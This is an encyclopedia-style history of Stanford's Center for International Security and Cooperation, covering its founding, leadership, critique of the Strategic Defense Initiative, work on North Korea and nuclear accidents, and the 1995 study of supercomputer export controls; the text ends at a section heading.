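# Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC): From Arms Control to the Security of Emerging Technology

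## How the center was founded and how it works

The Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) is a research and teaching center within Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI). CISAC's scholars first studied nuclear weapons and the treaties that limit them, and have since added civil wars, terrorism, computer security, biological threats and artificial intelligence. They teach undergraduates, train younger researchers and advise governments, and many have worked for one. The center is separate from the US National Academy of Sciences committee with the same initials, which dates from 1980 and covers a similar subject.

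### From a course to a center

CISAC traces its origins to the mass teach-ins on campus during the Vietnam War. At one of them, John Lewis, a political scientist who studied China, met the law professor John Barton and Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who ran the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC). They found that students knew little about war or how governments make security policy. Lewis remembered it a little differently at the center's anniversary party (transcript in CISAC 2009). He said Panofsky had invited him to SLAC to talk about the war to several hundred employees on the lawn, and afterwards suggested a serious course for students. Lewis was willing because Stanford's president had hired him away from Cornell in 1968 and asked him to build centers.

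The course, "Arms Control and Disarmament", began in 1970. Disarmament means getting rid of weapons. Under arms control, rivals keep weapons but accept limits on their number, type, testing or use, to make war less likely or less destructive. These agreements are hard to reach because the parties are enemies. *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), CISAC's notice of a talk by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, describes them as rare even where both sides could gain.

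Lewis lectured on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. Panofsky and a fellow physicist, Sidney Drell, explained the weapons and the nuclear fuel cycle. The fuel cycle is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Barton covered the efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, the historians Gordon Craig and Peter Paret covered Europe and NATO, and Joshua Lederberg of the medical school covered chemical and biological weapons. Lewis recalled that the course had 300 students the first time it was taught and, at one point, twenty-three teachers. In a related course, students played Soviet and American negotiators and had to decide how to limit missiles that carry several warheads each. Barton repeated a boast that the students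 had solved the problem long before the real negotiators addressed it.

Much of this teaching was about strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. CISAC's *Strategic Stability during the Cold War and Beyond* (2026), which announces a talk by the security scholar Robert Litwak, explains that this condition arose once the United States and the Soviet Union each had forces that could survive a first strike and hit back, because neither could then gain by attacking first in a crisis. Litwak thinks the condition is now weakening because a country may be tempted to attack its rival's nuclear command systems through cyberspace or outer space.

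The course grew into a center with funding from the Ford Foundation. In 1973 a grant paid for developing the course and writing a textbook. A year later the foundation gave the program five years of support for training, research and outreach. In 1978 it gave endowment funds to Stanford and three other university centers, and Stanford agreed to match its share. Unlike the earlier grants, the endowment would provide income every year without running out. Stanford completed the match in 1983 and on 16 May formally established the Center for International Security and Arms Control, as CISAC was then named.

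People therefore date CISAC's founding either to 1970, counting from the course and the program around it, or to 1983, counting from the center itself. Siegfried Hecker, then co-director, said at the center's 25th anniversary party in 2009 that CISAC "started" in 1970, and the records in Stanford University Archives' *Stanford University, Center for International Security and Cooperation, records* also begin that year. The organizers held the party in the center's twenty-sixth year because they counted from its first full academic year, 1983–84.

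The textbook, *International Arms Control*, came out in 1976, and a second edition, edited by Coit Blacker and Gloria Duffy, followed in 1984. CISAC's history calls it the standard textbook on the subject, while the guide to the archive describes only the second edition that way. The guide is weak independent support for the claim because it otherwise repeats CISAC's history almost word for word. Duffy said at the party that teachers around the English-speaking world had used both editions, which is plausible, though she had edited one of them.

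### Two directors and a three-part mission

Lewis, from the social sciences, and Drell, from physics, became the first co-directors, and the center has kept this arrangement. CISAC's *Scott Sagan to Co-Lead Center for International Security and Cooperation* attributes this to a belief that the most pressing security problems need scholars with different training and experience.

The career of Rodney Ewing, a mineralogist who became science co-director in 2017, makes this general idea more concrete. Ewing had spent decades working on nuclear waste, beginning with technical questions such as which materials would hold it safely. In CISAC's notice of his appointment, he said that technical solutions had not been enough, and that he now studied why universities, national laboratories and federal agencies fail to arrive at them. A mineralogist can say how a waste form will behave underground,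 but explaining why an agency ignores the answer requires studying organizations.

Whether the pairing works in practice is less certain. At the 2009 party, William Perry, a former co-director, praised the mixture of political and physical scientists but added, "I don't think we do it well enough." The mixture has extended beyond the two directors. CISAC's *Center for International Security and Cooperation*, an overview from Ewing's early years in the post, lists an executive committee of ten that includes a computer scientist, a developmental biologist, a psychologist, two historians and a professor of law.

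Work of this kind is hard to do at a university because departments hire and promote people for contributions to a single discipline. Duffy recalled that Drell had to fight for regular faculty appointments for policy scholars, including Blacker, the former astronaut Sally Ride and the weapons analyst Ted Postol. In about 1991, Scott Sagan, a political scientist who works on nuclear weapons, asked people at Stanford whether he should accept an offer from a rival university. One senior colleague outside the center advised him to go somewhere that made interdisciplinary research easier, and a dean told him to find another field because the Cold War was over.

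The center describes its mission as producing policy-relevant research, training new specialists, and influencing policymaking. CISAC's history uses the word "influence", while the Freeman Spogli Institute's *James Fearon to Co-Lead the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026) uses the milder "inform". Publications and students are easy to count, but the evidence of influence is mostly testimony, which tends to come from people with a stake in it. For example, CISAC's history states that Mikhail Gorbachev, lecturing at Stanford in 1990, singled out the work of Stanford and CISAC researchers in bridging Cold War hostilities. Lynn Eden, who was acting co-director in 2009, told guests at a party that a colleague had got a line into the speech and that Gorbachev "may have actually mentioned" the center's work. The historian David Holloway called back that it hadn't been him,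 "but it was understood!"

The center exerts influence partly through Track II diplomacy, which consists of unofficial talks between scholars, scientists and former officials of different countries. These talks are most useful when governments are barely speaking. Lewis led a delegation to China almost every year in the 1980s. Perry, who saw the results from inside the Pentagon, said that official talks with China, when they finally began, built on the unofficial ones. His account is better evidence than most because he had used the contacts as an official, though he was also a friend of Lewis and a member of the center.

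The end of the Cold War disrupted the center's research. Eden remembered fellows whose dissertations on the Soviet Union lost their subject almost overnight. Researchers at the center turned to civil wars, peacekeeping, peace settlements and the safeguarding of nuclear weapons, and did some early work on computer security. In 1998 the center moved to larger quarters in Encina Hall and replaced "Arms Control" in its name with "Cooperation". The stated reason was its broader mandate, and the new name kept the same initials.

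### Fellows and students

Most CISAC researchers come as fellows, who spend an academic year writing, attending seminars and working with the faculty. The program initially leaned toward science. In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, gave the center a grant to bring in mid-career scientists to work on international security. Fellows also came from abroad, including Arseny Berezin, a physicist from Leningrad who arrived in 1989 and who Holloway thought was the first Russian.

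The current intake includes few scientists. CISAC's list for 2026–27 has four doctoral students, five postdoctoral researchers and four lieutenant colonels, who come as visiting scholars. One of the nine civilians is a nuclear engineer and another builds mathematical models of epidemics. The others work mainly on politics, law or history. The 2025–26 list also has nine civilians and four officers, and the civilians all study politics, diplomacy or conflict. The center still wants scientists, and its call for applications for 2026–27 had separate categories for natural science or engineering and for biotechnology. But the two lists suggest that the Carnegie idea of turning working scientists toward security now accounts for a small part of the program. Donors also shape the intake. The MacArthur Foundation supports a fellowship in nuclear security, and the Motwani Jadeja Foundation supports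 fellowships on India and the United States.

The center added an honors program for undergraduates in 2000. Students from any major write a thesis on international security and spend time in Washington meeting people who work in the field. Jessica McLaughlin, who graduated in 2005 in management science and engineering, modeled how intelligence analysts should change their minds, with the Iraq war as her test case. She used Bayesian updating, a rule for revising a probability as new evidence arrives. Her adviser was Michael May, a physicist and former director of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory.

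### Perry and the traffic with government

Perry first came to Stanford for advice. He was a mathematician who had founded and run the technology company ESL, and from 1977 to 1981 he was the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. About a year after the United States recognized China, President Carter asked him to lead the first American military delegation there. Perry told the 2009 party that he found nobody in the Defense Department knew anything about modern China. A State Department official sent him to Lewis, and the two spent an evening talking about China over dinner. In 1981, after leaving government, Perry stopped by to thank Lewis, who showed him a room down the hall and told him it was his office.

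Perry was co-director from 1988 to 1993, deputy secretary of defense in 1993 and 1994, and secretary of defense from February 1994 to January 1997, according to CISAC's *William J. Perry*. He then returned to Stanford full-time. While co-director, he had been a half-time professor, according to the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, and he was also chairman of Technology Strategies & Alliances, a firm he had founded in 1985. CISAC now lists him as an emeritus professor, "Not in Residence". In 2026, the nuclear scholar Jeffrey Lewis took up a lectureship named after Perry (CISAC 2026).

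Perry thought this sort of career was good for the country. He told the party that people build up intellectual capital at a university and use it in government. He answered critics of this "revolving door" by saying that movement between universities, industry and government gives American national security policy a quality of judgment that no other country can match, but he offered no comparison with other countries to support this.

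Perry's defense describes what government gains, but the worry about revolving doors at universities is about what scholarship loses. Someone who hopes for another appointment has a reason to go easy on the officials who will make it, and someone with a firm on the side has a reason to go easy on its customers. Sagan has come closer to addressing this worry. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's 2026 announcement, he described university scholars as nonpartisan and free of "bureaucratic inertia", and so able to work out which policies would make the world safer. That is a fair account of the independence tenure can provide, but it does not cover people who expect to leave the university.

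People also leave the center for government and industry. Colin Kahl gave up the co-directorship in 2021 to become under secretary of defense for policy, and now directs FSI. Fearon advised the Pentagon in 2021 and 2022. Eden told the party that Paul Stockton, who came to the center from a senator's staff, had explained that he couldn't take the lying anymore. By 2009 he was returning to Washington as an assistant secretary of defense. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former co-director and former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the AI company Anthropic in 2026, having served since January on the trust that helps oversee it, according to Social Science Space's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). None of these moves shows that anyone softened a conclusion, but they are a reason to judge the center's studies by their arguments and give less weight to its reputation for independence.

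### The co-directors since 1983

On the science side, Drell's successors were Perry, then May from 1993, the planetary scientist Christopher Chyba, Hecker, the microbiologist David Relman and, from 2017, Ewing. Walsh (2026) reported in *'A cornerstone'* that May died in May 2026 at 100. In the other post, Holloway followed Lewis, and Sagan served from 1998 to 2012, followed by Cuéllar, the political scientist Amy Zegart and Kahl. When Kahl left for the Pentagon, Harold Trinkunas filled in until Sagan returned in 2021. The scientists' fields follow the center's agenda fairly closely. Perry, May and Hecker came from the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories, and Relman's appointment reflected the newer interest in biological threats.

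Ewing died on 13 July 2024, aged 77, according to Stanford Report's *Rod Ewing, geoscientist and nuclear security expert, has died* (2024). He had served alongside Zegart, Kahl and Sagan in turn, according to CISAC's notice to its friends (2024). The science post then seems to have stayed empty, as the announcements of the next two co-directors name nobody who held it in the interval, even temporarily. The gap will have lasted nearly two and a half years by the time the new appointee starts, a long time for a center that presents the pairing of disciplines as its founding principle.

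James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on the causes of war, succeeded Sagan on 16 September 2026. His current research includes AI and nuclear deterrence. Mykel Kochenderfer is due to become the next science co-director on 1 January 2027, according to CISAC's *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026). He is an aerospace engineer whose research led to a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and he now also works on AI safety. As a Stanford undergraduate, he took Sagan's class "International Security in a Changing World", which developed directly from the course that Lewis, Panofsky and Barton started in 1970.

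## Arms control: limiting nuclear weapons and preventing accidents

On 23 March 1983, less than eight weeks before Stanford formally established the center, President Ronald Reagan announced a research program that challenged the kind of arms control the center's founders taught. He wanted defenses that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", so that Americans would no longer have to rely on deterrence. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars. Lakoff and York (1989) concluded in *A Shield in Space?* that Reagan had made the decision without consulting the cabinet, the State Department or the Defense Department.

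### The 1984 study of missile defense

The center's main reply was a short book, *The Reagan strategic defense initiative* (Drell, Farley and Holloway, 1985), which opposed SDI both as a near-perfect shield for the population and as a partial defense meant to strengthen deterrence. Drell was then co-director, Philip Farley had been a US arms control official, and Holloway specialized in Soviet defense policy. The International Strategic Institute at Stanford first published the book in 1984, and the journal *International Security* carried a shorter version, *Preserving the ABM treaty*, that autumn.

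Their argument begins with whether a missile defense could work. A Soviet missile would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States. According to Schoenblog's *Assessing the Technological Feasibility and Political Desirability of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), its engines would burn for about five minutes, and the missile would release its warheads over the next few minutes. The warheads would then coast through space for about twenty minutes and re-enter the atmosphere about a minute before impact. The best time to strike is while the engines burn, because the exhaust is easy to see and one hit destroys every warhead aboard.

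Supporters of SDI hoped to combine several layers of defense. In an example from Wang's class slides, *Preserving the ABM Treaty*, three layers that each stop 90 percent of the warheads reaching them let through only 8 of 8,000. If each layer stopped 70 percent, 216 would get through, and at 50 percent, 1,000 would. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but an attacker who disrupted shared sensors or communication links could weaken all of them at once.

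The next premise is that the Soviet Union could defeat each proposed weapon more cheaply than the United States could build it. Laser satellites follow predictable orbits, so space mines (small satellites that trail a target and explode on command) could destroy them. Even Edward Teller, the physicist who had encouraged Reagan's hopes, thought permanent battle stations in space were too vulnerable, according to an essay in the New York Review of Books. Teller preferred X-ray lasers, which would be powered by a nuclear explosion and launched only when an attack began. But because the earth is curved, they would have to be launched from near Soviet territory to reach the missiles in time. Air also absorbs X-rays, so a missile that finished burning its fuel inside the atmosphere would be safe from them. Drell and his co-authors wrote that "the offense can use the opacity of the atmosphere to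 defeat them". This is probably their best technical point, since aiming the laser more accurately would not solve the problem.

Once the warheads are coasting, the defender has to tell them apart from decoys. In space a light balloon travels on the same path as a heavy warhead, and an attacker can make warheads look like balloons. Postol, the center's weapons analyst, called this problem "the Achilles' heel of the program". When supporters compared hitting a missile to hitting the moon, Drell replied that "the moon doesn't shoot back", as Duffy recalled in the party transcript that CISAC published.

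Drell and his co-authors also doubted the administration's assumptions about cost. The administration planned to spend $26 billion from 1985 to 1989, mostly to find out what was possible. A country that then built a shield would also have to maintain its own missiles, because it could not rely on the shield alone, while its rival added warheads and decoys. They did accept that missile silos were easier to defend than cities, where a defense fails if even a few warheads get through. A silo defense succeeds if the attacker has to use more warheads than it destroys.

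The political half of the argument rests on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty allowed each superpower a small number of ground-based interceptors and banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The reasoning was that a country facing a weak defense has less reason to build more missiles. SDI could comply with the treaty as research, but the weapons it was meant to produce would violate it. According to a policy paper in the Reagan Library (2025), the administration later decided that a broader reading of the treaty, which would permit developing and testing systems based on new physical principles, was "fully justified". It still maintained that SDI complied with the treaty. The change bore out the worry at Stanford that compliance might be temporary.

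Holloway's knowledge of the Soviet Union mattered most in predicting how Moscow would respond. The three expected Soviet leaders to see SDI as a bid for superiority and to answer with defenses and more missiles of their own. They also described Soviet improvements to the missile defenses around Moscow, a new radar of doubtful legality, and reported tests of an anti-aircraft missile against ballistic warheads, which would have broken the treaty. But they found no firm evidence that Moscow planned to abandon the treaty. They thought allies in Europe and Asia might doubt American guarantees and start their own nuclear programs. A *Foreign Affairs* reviewer, whom CISAC quotes on its page for *The Reagan Strategic Defense Initiative*, thought this political analysis was the most valuable part, since the technical chapters confirmed what other reports had found.

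The three scholars recommended limiting SDI to a search for scientific possibilities, consulting the Soviet Union about the treaty, and recognizing that the treaty would do more for American security than SDI would.

### The defenders' answers and the end of the program

Supporters answered that SDI was only research and would take years, leaving plenty of time to debate the consequences. According to a State Department case study released by the Nautilus Institute (2012), they also pointed to the Soviet Union's own long-standing defense programs and to Reagan's idea of sharing the technology.

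The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* (1985) argued at length that missile defense could itself bring cuts in offensive weapons. It said that the treaties of the 1970s had not reduced the number of warheads, and that the Soviet Union had returned to talks partly because SDI worried it. Some Soviet countermeasures would help too, since a missile redesigned to fly faster might have to carry fewer warheads. Defenses would also insure both sides against cheating, which becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink, because a small secret stock of warheads hardly matters when each side has thousands but could be decisive if each had 300.

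The point about cheating is sound, and the study's technical objections do not refute it, because stopping a few dozen warheads is much easier than stopping 8,000. But it supports building defenses after deep cuts rather than before. If defenses come first, each side may fear that the other will strike and then use its shield to stop retaliation with the surviving weapons. Heritage replied that a shield good enough for this was decades away, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that the shield would soon change Soviet behavior.

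Later events partly supported both sides of the SDI debate. An analysis in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* lists stopping SDI as one of Gorbachev's two main arms control aims, so the program probably did give Washington leverage. The superpowers then agreed to abolish intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and to cut long-range forces in 1991, without a missile shield and with the ABM Treaty still in force, as Drell and his co-authors had wanted. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, had thought SDI was best used as a bargaining chip, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, but Reagan refused to trade it away.

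At the 2009 party, Duffy made a much larger claim for the center, saying that its work on SDI "became the basis for the eventual cancellation of that program". In May 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's defense secretary, did announce the "end of the Star Wars era", after the government had spent more than $30 billion on the program, according to the GAO (1993), the congressional audit office. But Aspin renamed the organization and kept national defense as its second aim, after defense against shorter-range missiles. Spring (1993), in *Aspin's "Star Wars" Deception*, complained that this was more politics than substance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Star Wars After 10 Years* (1993) describes the program Clinton inherited as already largely ground-based and aimed at shorter-range missiles.

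The main reason for the change was the collapse of the Soviet Union, which "sealed the fate for Star Wars," as the Army historian Lang (2018) wrote in *SMDC History*. Congress had been trimming the program for years, and gave it $3.5 billion of the $5.35 billion that Reagan requested for fiscal 1987, Physics Today reported. CISAC's scholars were also among many critics. Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) reached similar conclusions in the same season in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*. More than 700 scientists, including 54 Nobel laureates, signed an appeal against the program in May 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* (1985). In 1988 Congress's technology office warned that the system would probably suffer a "catastrophic failure" the first time it was needed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’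 Wouldn’t Work*.

Any special influence CISAC had may have come through people in the Pentagon. Perry was Aspin's deputy at the time of the announcement, and Duffy worked there under both men. But she offered no evidence that anyone there relied on the study, and the Soviet collapse better explains the timing. It is fair to say that the center contributed to the criticism that made SDI easier to shrink. The treaty the center had defended lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

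### Talking to adversaries

Soviet physicists had reached the same view of missile defense earlier. By 1968 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and senior colleagues had concluded that defending against a massed attack was unrealistic, but a member of the Politburo refused to let him publish. Holloway told this story in a tribute to Drell that CISAC published alongside one to Lewis by Fingar (2018). Drell had met Sakharov at a physics conference in Moscow in 1974, and they became friends. When the Soviet government invited Drell to discuss arms control in 1982, he insisted on being able to see Sakharov's wife, Elena Bonner, as a condition. He gave her his recent speeches to take to Sakharov, who was then in internal exile.

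Sakharov answered with an open letter in *Foreign Affairs* that gave qualified support to the MX, a large new American missile that Drell opposed. Drell replied that a missile in a vulnerable silo was in effect a first-strike weapon, because a Soviet attack could destroy it before the United States launched it. Sakharov later wrote that their differences were smaller than he had thought. Such an exchange can be useful because neither man spoke for a government, so each could concede a point without making a concession in official negotiations.

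Lewis tried to make such contacts permanent. Thomas Fingar, a former student and colleague, recalled that one of Lewis's favorite Chinese words was *jizhi*, or mechanism, and that Lewis wanted arrangements that would still exist when the next problem arose. His interest in China was also connected with missile defense. In the late 1960s the US government justified its Safeguard system partly as protection from a Chinese leadership that supposedly did not care how many of its people died. Lewis thought the system would reduce stability, and he also worked to improve what American schools taught about China.

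The results with the Soviet Union were more modest. Lewis and Holloway went to Moscow three times in the mid-1980s to build contacts with Soviet institutions. One result was the fellowship of Berezin, the physicist from Leningrad, who went into business after returning home and did no more work on arms control. Gorbachev reportedly praised the center in 1990. CISAC presents this as fact, but Eden's memory is weak evidence for it, because she did not get in to hear him and could not say whether Holloway or Lewis had arranged the line. Even a clear record of the line would show only that someone at Stanford had access to the people preparing the speech.

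In January 1986 Drell wrote to Gorbachev asking him to let Sakharov return to Moscow, and Gorbachev allowed it that December. Holloway doubted that the letter had played a part, but believed that the long campaign in the West, to which Drell had contributed a great deal, had forced Gorbachev to decide.

The center's visits to North Korea produced more concrete evidence. Hecker, a metallurgist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, first went with Lewis to Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site, in January 2004. His hosts handed him a jar that they said contained plutonium metal. Its weight and warmth were consistent with the claim, but he later told the Senate that he had seen no proof that North Korea could build a bomb.

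In November 2010, a year and a half after international inspectors had left, Hecker returned to North Korea with Lewis and Robert Carlin, a former US intelligence analyst. Officials showed them the building site of a small light-water reactor, then took them to a window above a hall full of gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Hecker had expected a few small groups of centrifuges at most, but he saw more than a thousand in neat rows, with a modern control room. The officials said that there were 2,000 centrifuges and that the machines were already making low-enriched uranium to fuel the reactor. Hecker estimated that the plant, with its piping rearranged, could make enough highly enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year.

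The visit settled an argument over whether North Korea had a serious enrichment program. Hecker could also infer that its engineers had practiced at another site, because nobody builds such a plant from nothing in eighteen months. But he could not find that site, or confirm through a window that the machines he saw were running or what they were making. His hosts chose what to show and when, and presumably wanted Washington to hear about it. Although such a visit can prove that something exists, it is almost useless for proving that something doesn't, which requires inspectors with the right to return and to look where the host doesn't want them to.

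### Sagan on nuclear accidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined how nuclear weapons might explode, or start a war, without any government deciding to use them. He used American military records to compare two theories about dangerous technology. Researchers have since applied both theories to AI.

In his normal accident theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily follow. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. Such accidents may be very rare, and are "normal" only in the sense that they result from how the system is built. Adding backups may not help, because each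 backup is another part that can interact with the rest.

High reliability theory is more hopeful. Todd La Porte and other researchers, many of them at Berkeley, had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have remarkably few accidents for such dangerous work. They credited leaders who put safety first, ample backups, constant training that lets junior staff act on their own, and a habit of learning from mistakes. Sagan thought American nuclear forces should have been a favorable case for this theory because they had money, discipline and an obvious motive to avoid accidents.

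One of his cases took place on the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the signal for interceptor aircraft armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. They were starting down the runway when an officer, who had learned of the mistake from Duluth, drove a car toward them with its lights flashing to stop them.

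The case fits Perrow's theory closely. The alarm was a safety device, and the danger came from an unexpected connection between it and another system. The crisis had also tightened the coupling, because pilots who might normally have questioned the signal had been told to treat it as real. The interceptors' job was to shoot down bombers, and they might have fired on the American bombers that were in the air on alert that night.

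No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, and no false alarm has started a war. Sagan argued that this record is compatible with both high reliability theory and Perrow's normal accident theory, since Perrow's predicts that accidents will be rare. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion were 1 percent every year, there would still be a 64 percent chance of getting through 45 years without one. Sagan therefore looked at near-accidents and at what the military learned from them. He found that units often had reason to hide or play down their mistakes, so the same kinds of failure recurred. This failure to learn is better evidence for Perrow's theory than the near-accidents themselves, which an optimist can count as successes for the last safeguard.

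La Porte objected that Sagan had set up a straw man. He said that he and his colleagues had described how a few organizations worked so safely, and had never promised that any organization could avoid accidents forever. His complaint about the label is reasonable, but the two schools still expect different results from backups and from learning. Sagan's records support Perrow's view on both, though they don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

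### After the Cold War

When the Soviet Union broke up, the greater worry was that its weapons and nuclear material would no longer be secure. Years before he joined CISAC, Hecker, then a laboratory director, was part of the first American delegation to Sarov, the closed city where Sakharov had worked. The American Nuclear Society later credited the trip with laying the foundation for programs to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet republics. At CISAC, Perry, David Bernstein and Michael McFaul studied how Russian arms factories could turn to civilian production. A factory without orders has an incentive to sell weapons to anyone, and its unpaid engineers to sell what they know. Perry then went to the Pentagon, where he oversaw the dismantling of Soviet weapons. By 1996, Ukraine had sent the last of its roughly 1,900 strategic warheads to Russia. Converting the factories proved much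 harder, as few of them found profitable civilian products.

Eden recalled that in the mid-1990s everyone called civil wars "ethnic conflict", and that she and Holloway began to think this "isn't quite right". Their doubt led the center to study civil wars, and they recruited Stephen Stedman to build up the subject. Fearon, now co-director, and his Stanford colleague David Laitin found evidence supporting this doubt in a 2003 study of 127 civil wars since 1945. Once they took income into account, ethnically diverse countries were no more likely than others to have a civil war. Poverty, political instability and rough terrain, all of which help small bands of rebels survive, were better predictors.

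Nuclear weapons returned to the center of attention in January 2007, when Perry, the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and the former senator Sam Nunn called in the *Wall Street Journal* for a world without them. They wanted the nuclear powers to give leaders more warning time, cut their forces, ban tests and secure bomb material, and they argued that the goal of abolition would make these steps persuasive to other countries. CISAC's history lists eight people who shared this vision, including Drell, Lewis, Hecker, Holloway and Sagan. But the campaign was at least as much the work of the Hoover Institution, where Shultz was based and where he and Drell had organized the conference that led to the article.

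Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, and John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, called the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons a fantasy and feared that it would distract from practical steps. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped create the theory of deterrence, made a deeper objection in 2009, in an issue of the journal *Daedalus* that Sagan co-edited. Countries that gave up their bombs would still know how to make them, and Schelling expected them to keep plans for rebuilding quickly. In any serious crisis, each would race to finish first, and the winner might be tempted to strike. The writer Jonathan Schell had argued in the 1980s that the ability to rebuild would itself deter cheating, because a cheat's advantage would not last. In Schelling's race, the advantage might last long enough for the winner to strike. Supporters of abolition therefore have to show that inspections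 could give months of warning. Relying on deterrence instead means accepting, indefinitely, the small yearly risk of an accident that Sagan described.

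## Controlling computers and securing networks

Arms control treaties limit weapons that governments own and can count. Computers used to design weapons are harder to limit because private companies make them and sell most of them for non-military use. The US government relied on export controls, which legally require sellers to get permission before selling certain goods or technology abroad. CISAC's first large study of digital technology, in 1995, was about whether export controls could still work for powerful computers.

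Export controls on supercomputers had worked well enough in the early 1980s. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, explains that the machines were then large and few, and needed long support from the manufacturer, so a country could hardly buy and run one in secret. By the end of the decade much smaller machines could do similar work, and American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. The government set its limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of how fast a computer could run in principle, which may be far from its speed on a real task. The controls began at 195 MTOPS in 1993, and by 1995 the government had raised the threshold to 1,500.

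### The 1995 computer study

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the study from Seymour Goodman, a professor of information systems at the University of Arizona who held a Carnegie fellowship at CISAC, and two colleagues. Goodman and one of the colleagues, Peter Wolcott, had already worked with three Russian specialists on a paper about the problem (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994, in *High-Performance Computing*). One of the Russians headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov.

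*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) began with three premises that must hold for any control on computer exports. The first is that people cannot solve some problems of great importance to national security, or can solve them only badly, without powerful computers. The second is that some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems. There is no reason for the policy unless both of these hold. The third is that the computers have features that make effective control possible.

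The third premise is about controllability, which means whether governments and sellers can track and restrict a machine at a cost they will bear. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) lists six factors that the study used to judge it:

- the computer's power
- how easily the owner can upgrade it
- its physical size
- how many units the makers have sold
- whether they sell directly or through resellers
- the price of the cheapest version

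The study's own summary lists seven factors. It leaves out price and adds the number of original suppliers and the time it takes to develop a new product. The reasoning behind both lists is much the same. A manufacturer knows where a room-sized machine is if its own engineers have to keep it running, but it soon loses track of a small one that a dealer resold and the owner upgraded by adding processors. Goodman and his co-authors allowed about two years for this to happen, since by then the first buyers are replacing their machines and the old ones go elsewhere.

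They used the premises to set a range for the limit. The lower end was the performance of the most powerful computer that was already beyond control, since any lower limit would be useless. In mid-1995 they put this at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. (GAO gives their figure for 1997 as 7,000.) The upper end was the performance at which important military uses began, since a higher limit would leave computers capable of those uses uncontrolled. They found that one group of uses, in weapons research and development, started at roughly 7,000 MTOPS, and another, which included battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles, started at 10,000.

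A limit of 6,000 MTOPS would therefore have made sense in 1995. But the study forecast that the computers needed for the research group would be uncontrollable by about 1997, and those for the other group by 2000. The three men concluded that the premises still held in the short term, though less strongly than in the Cold War, and recommended reviewing the limits every year. They also suspected that most military uses were already possible on uncontrollable computers, but admitted that they had not had time to review those uses fully.

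### The rules of January 1996

President Clinton announced new rules in October 1995, and they took effect the following January. They sorted countries into four tiers.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India and Israel | From 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, and above 7,000 for everyone else |
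| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Almost always, with refusal likely |

Suppose an American company wanted to sell a 5,000 MTOPS computer to a civilian university in China. Before 1996 the company needed a license, because the machine was well above the limit of 1,500, and officials could look into the university before the computer was shipped. Under the 1996 rules the company didn't need a license if the university really was a civilian user, but it had to decide that for itself and keep a record of the sale. If the physics department was doing weapons research, the sale did require a license. The company might have had no way of finding this out, because some of the relevant information was available only to the US government.

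Congress partly reversed this after American computers turned up in Russian and Chinese weapons facilities. Seventeen had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Under regulations issued in February 1998, the company in the example had to notify the Commerce Department before the sale, and the government had ten days to object and require a license. After delivery, an American official had to see the computer in person.

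These steps probably changed few sales. According to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, the government let most of 938 proposed exports go ahead without a license. It had completed only 104 of the 390 visits required for computers exported in fiscal year 1998. China had refused all such visits until June 1998. A visit mainly shows that the computer is where it should be, and officials from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it is easy to hide what a computer is being used for.

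The government approved 395 export licenses for these computers in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in 1997. Exports meanwhile rose from about 300 machines to more than 3,300, though GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain the whole change. Nearly three-quarters of the computers sold under the new rules up to September 1997 went to tier 1 countries. China bought 77, all without individual licenses.

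### The dispute over the evidence

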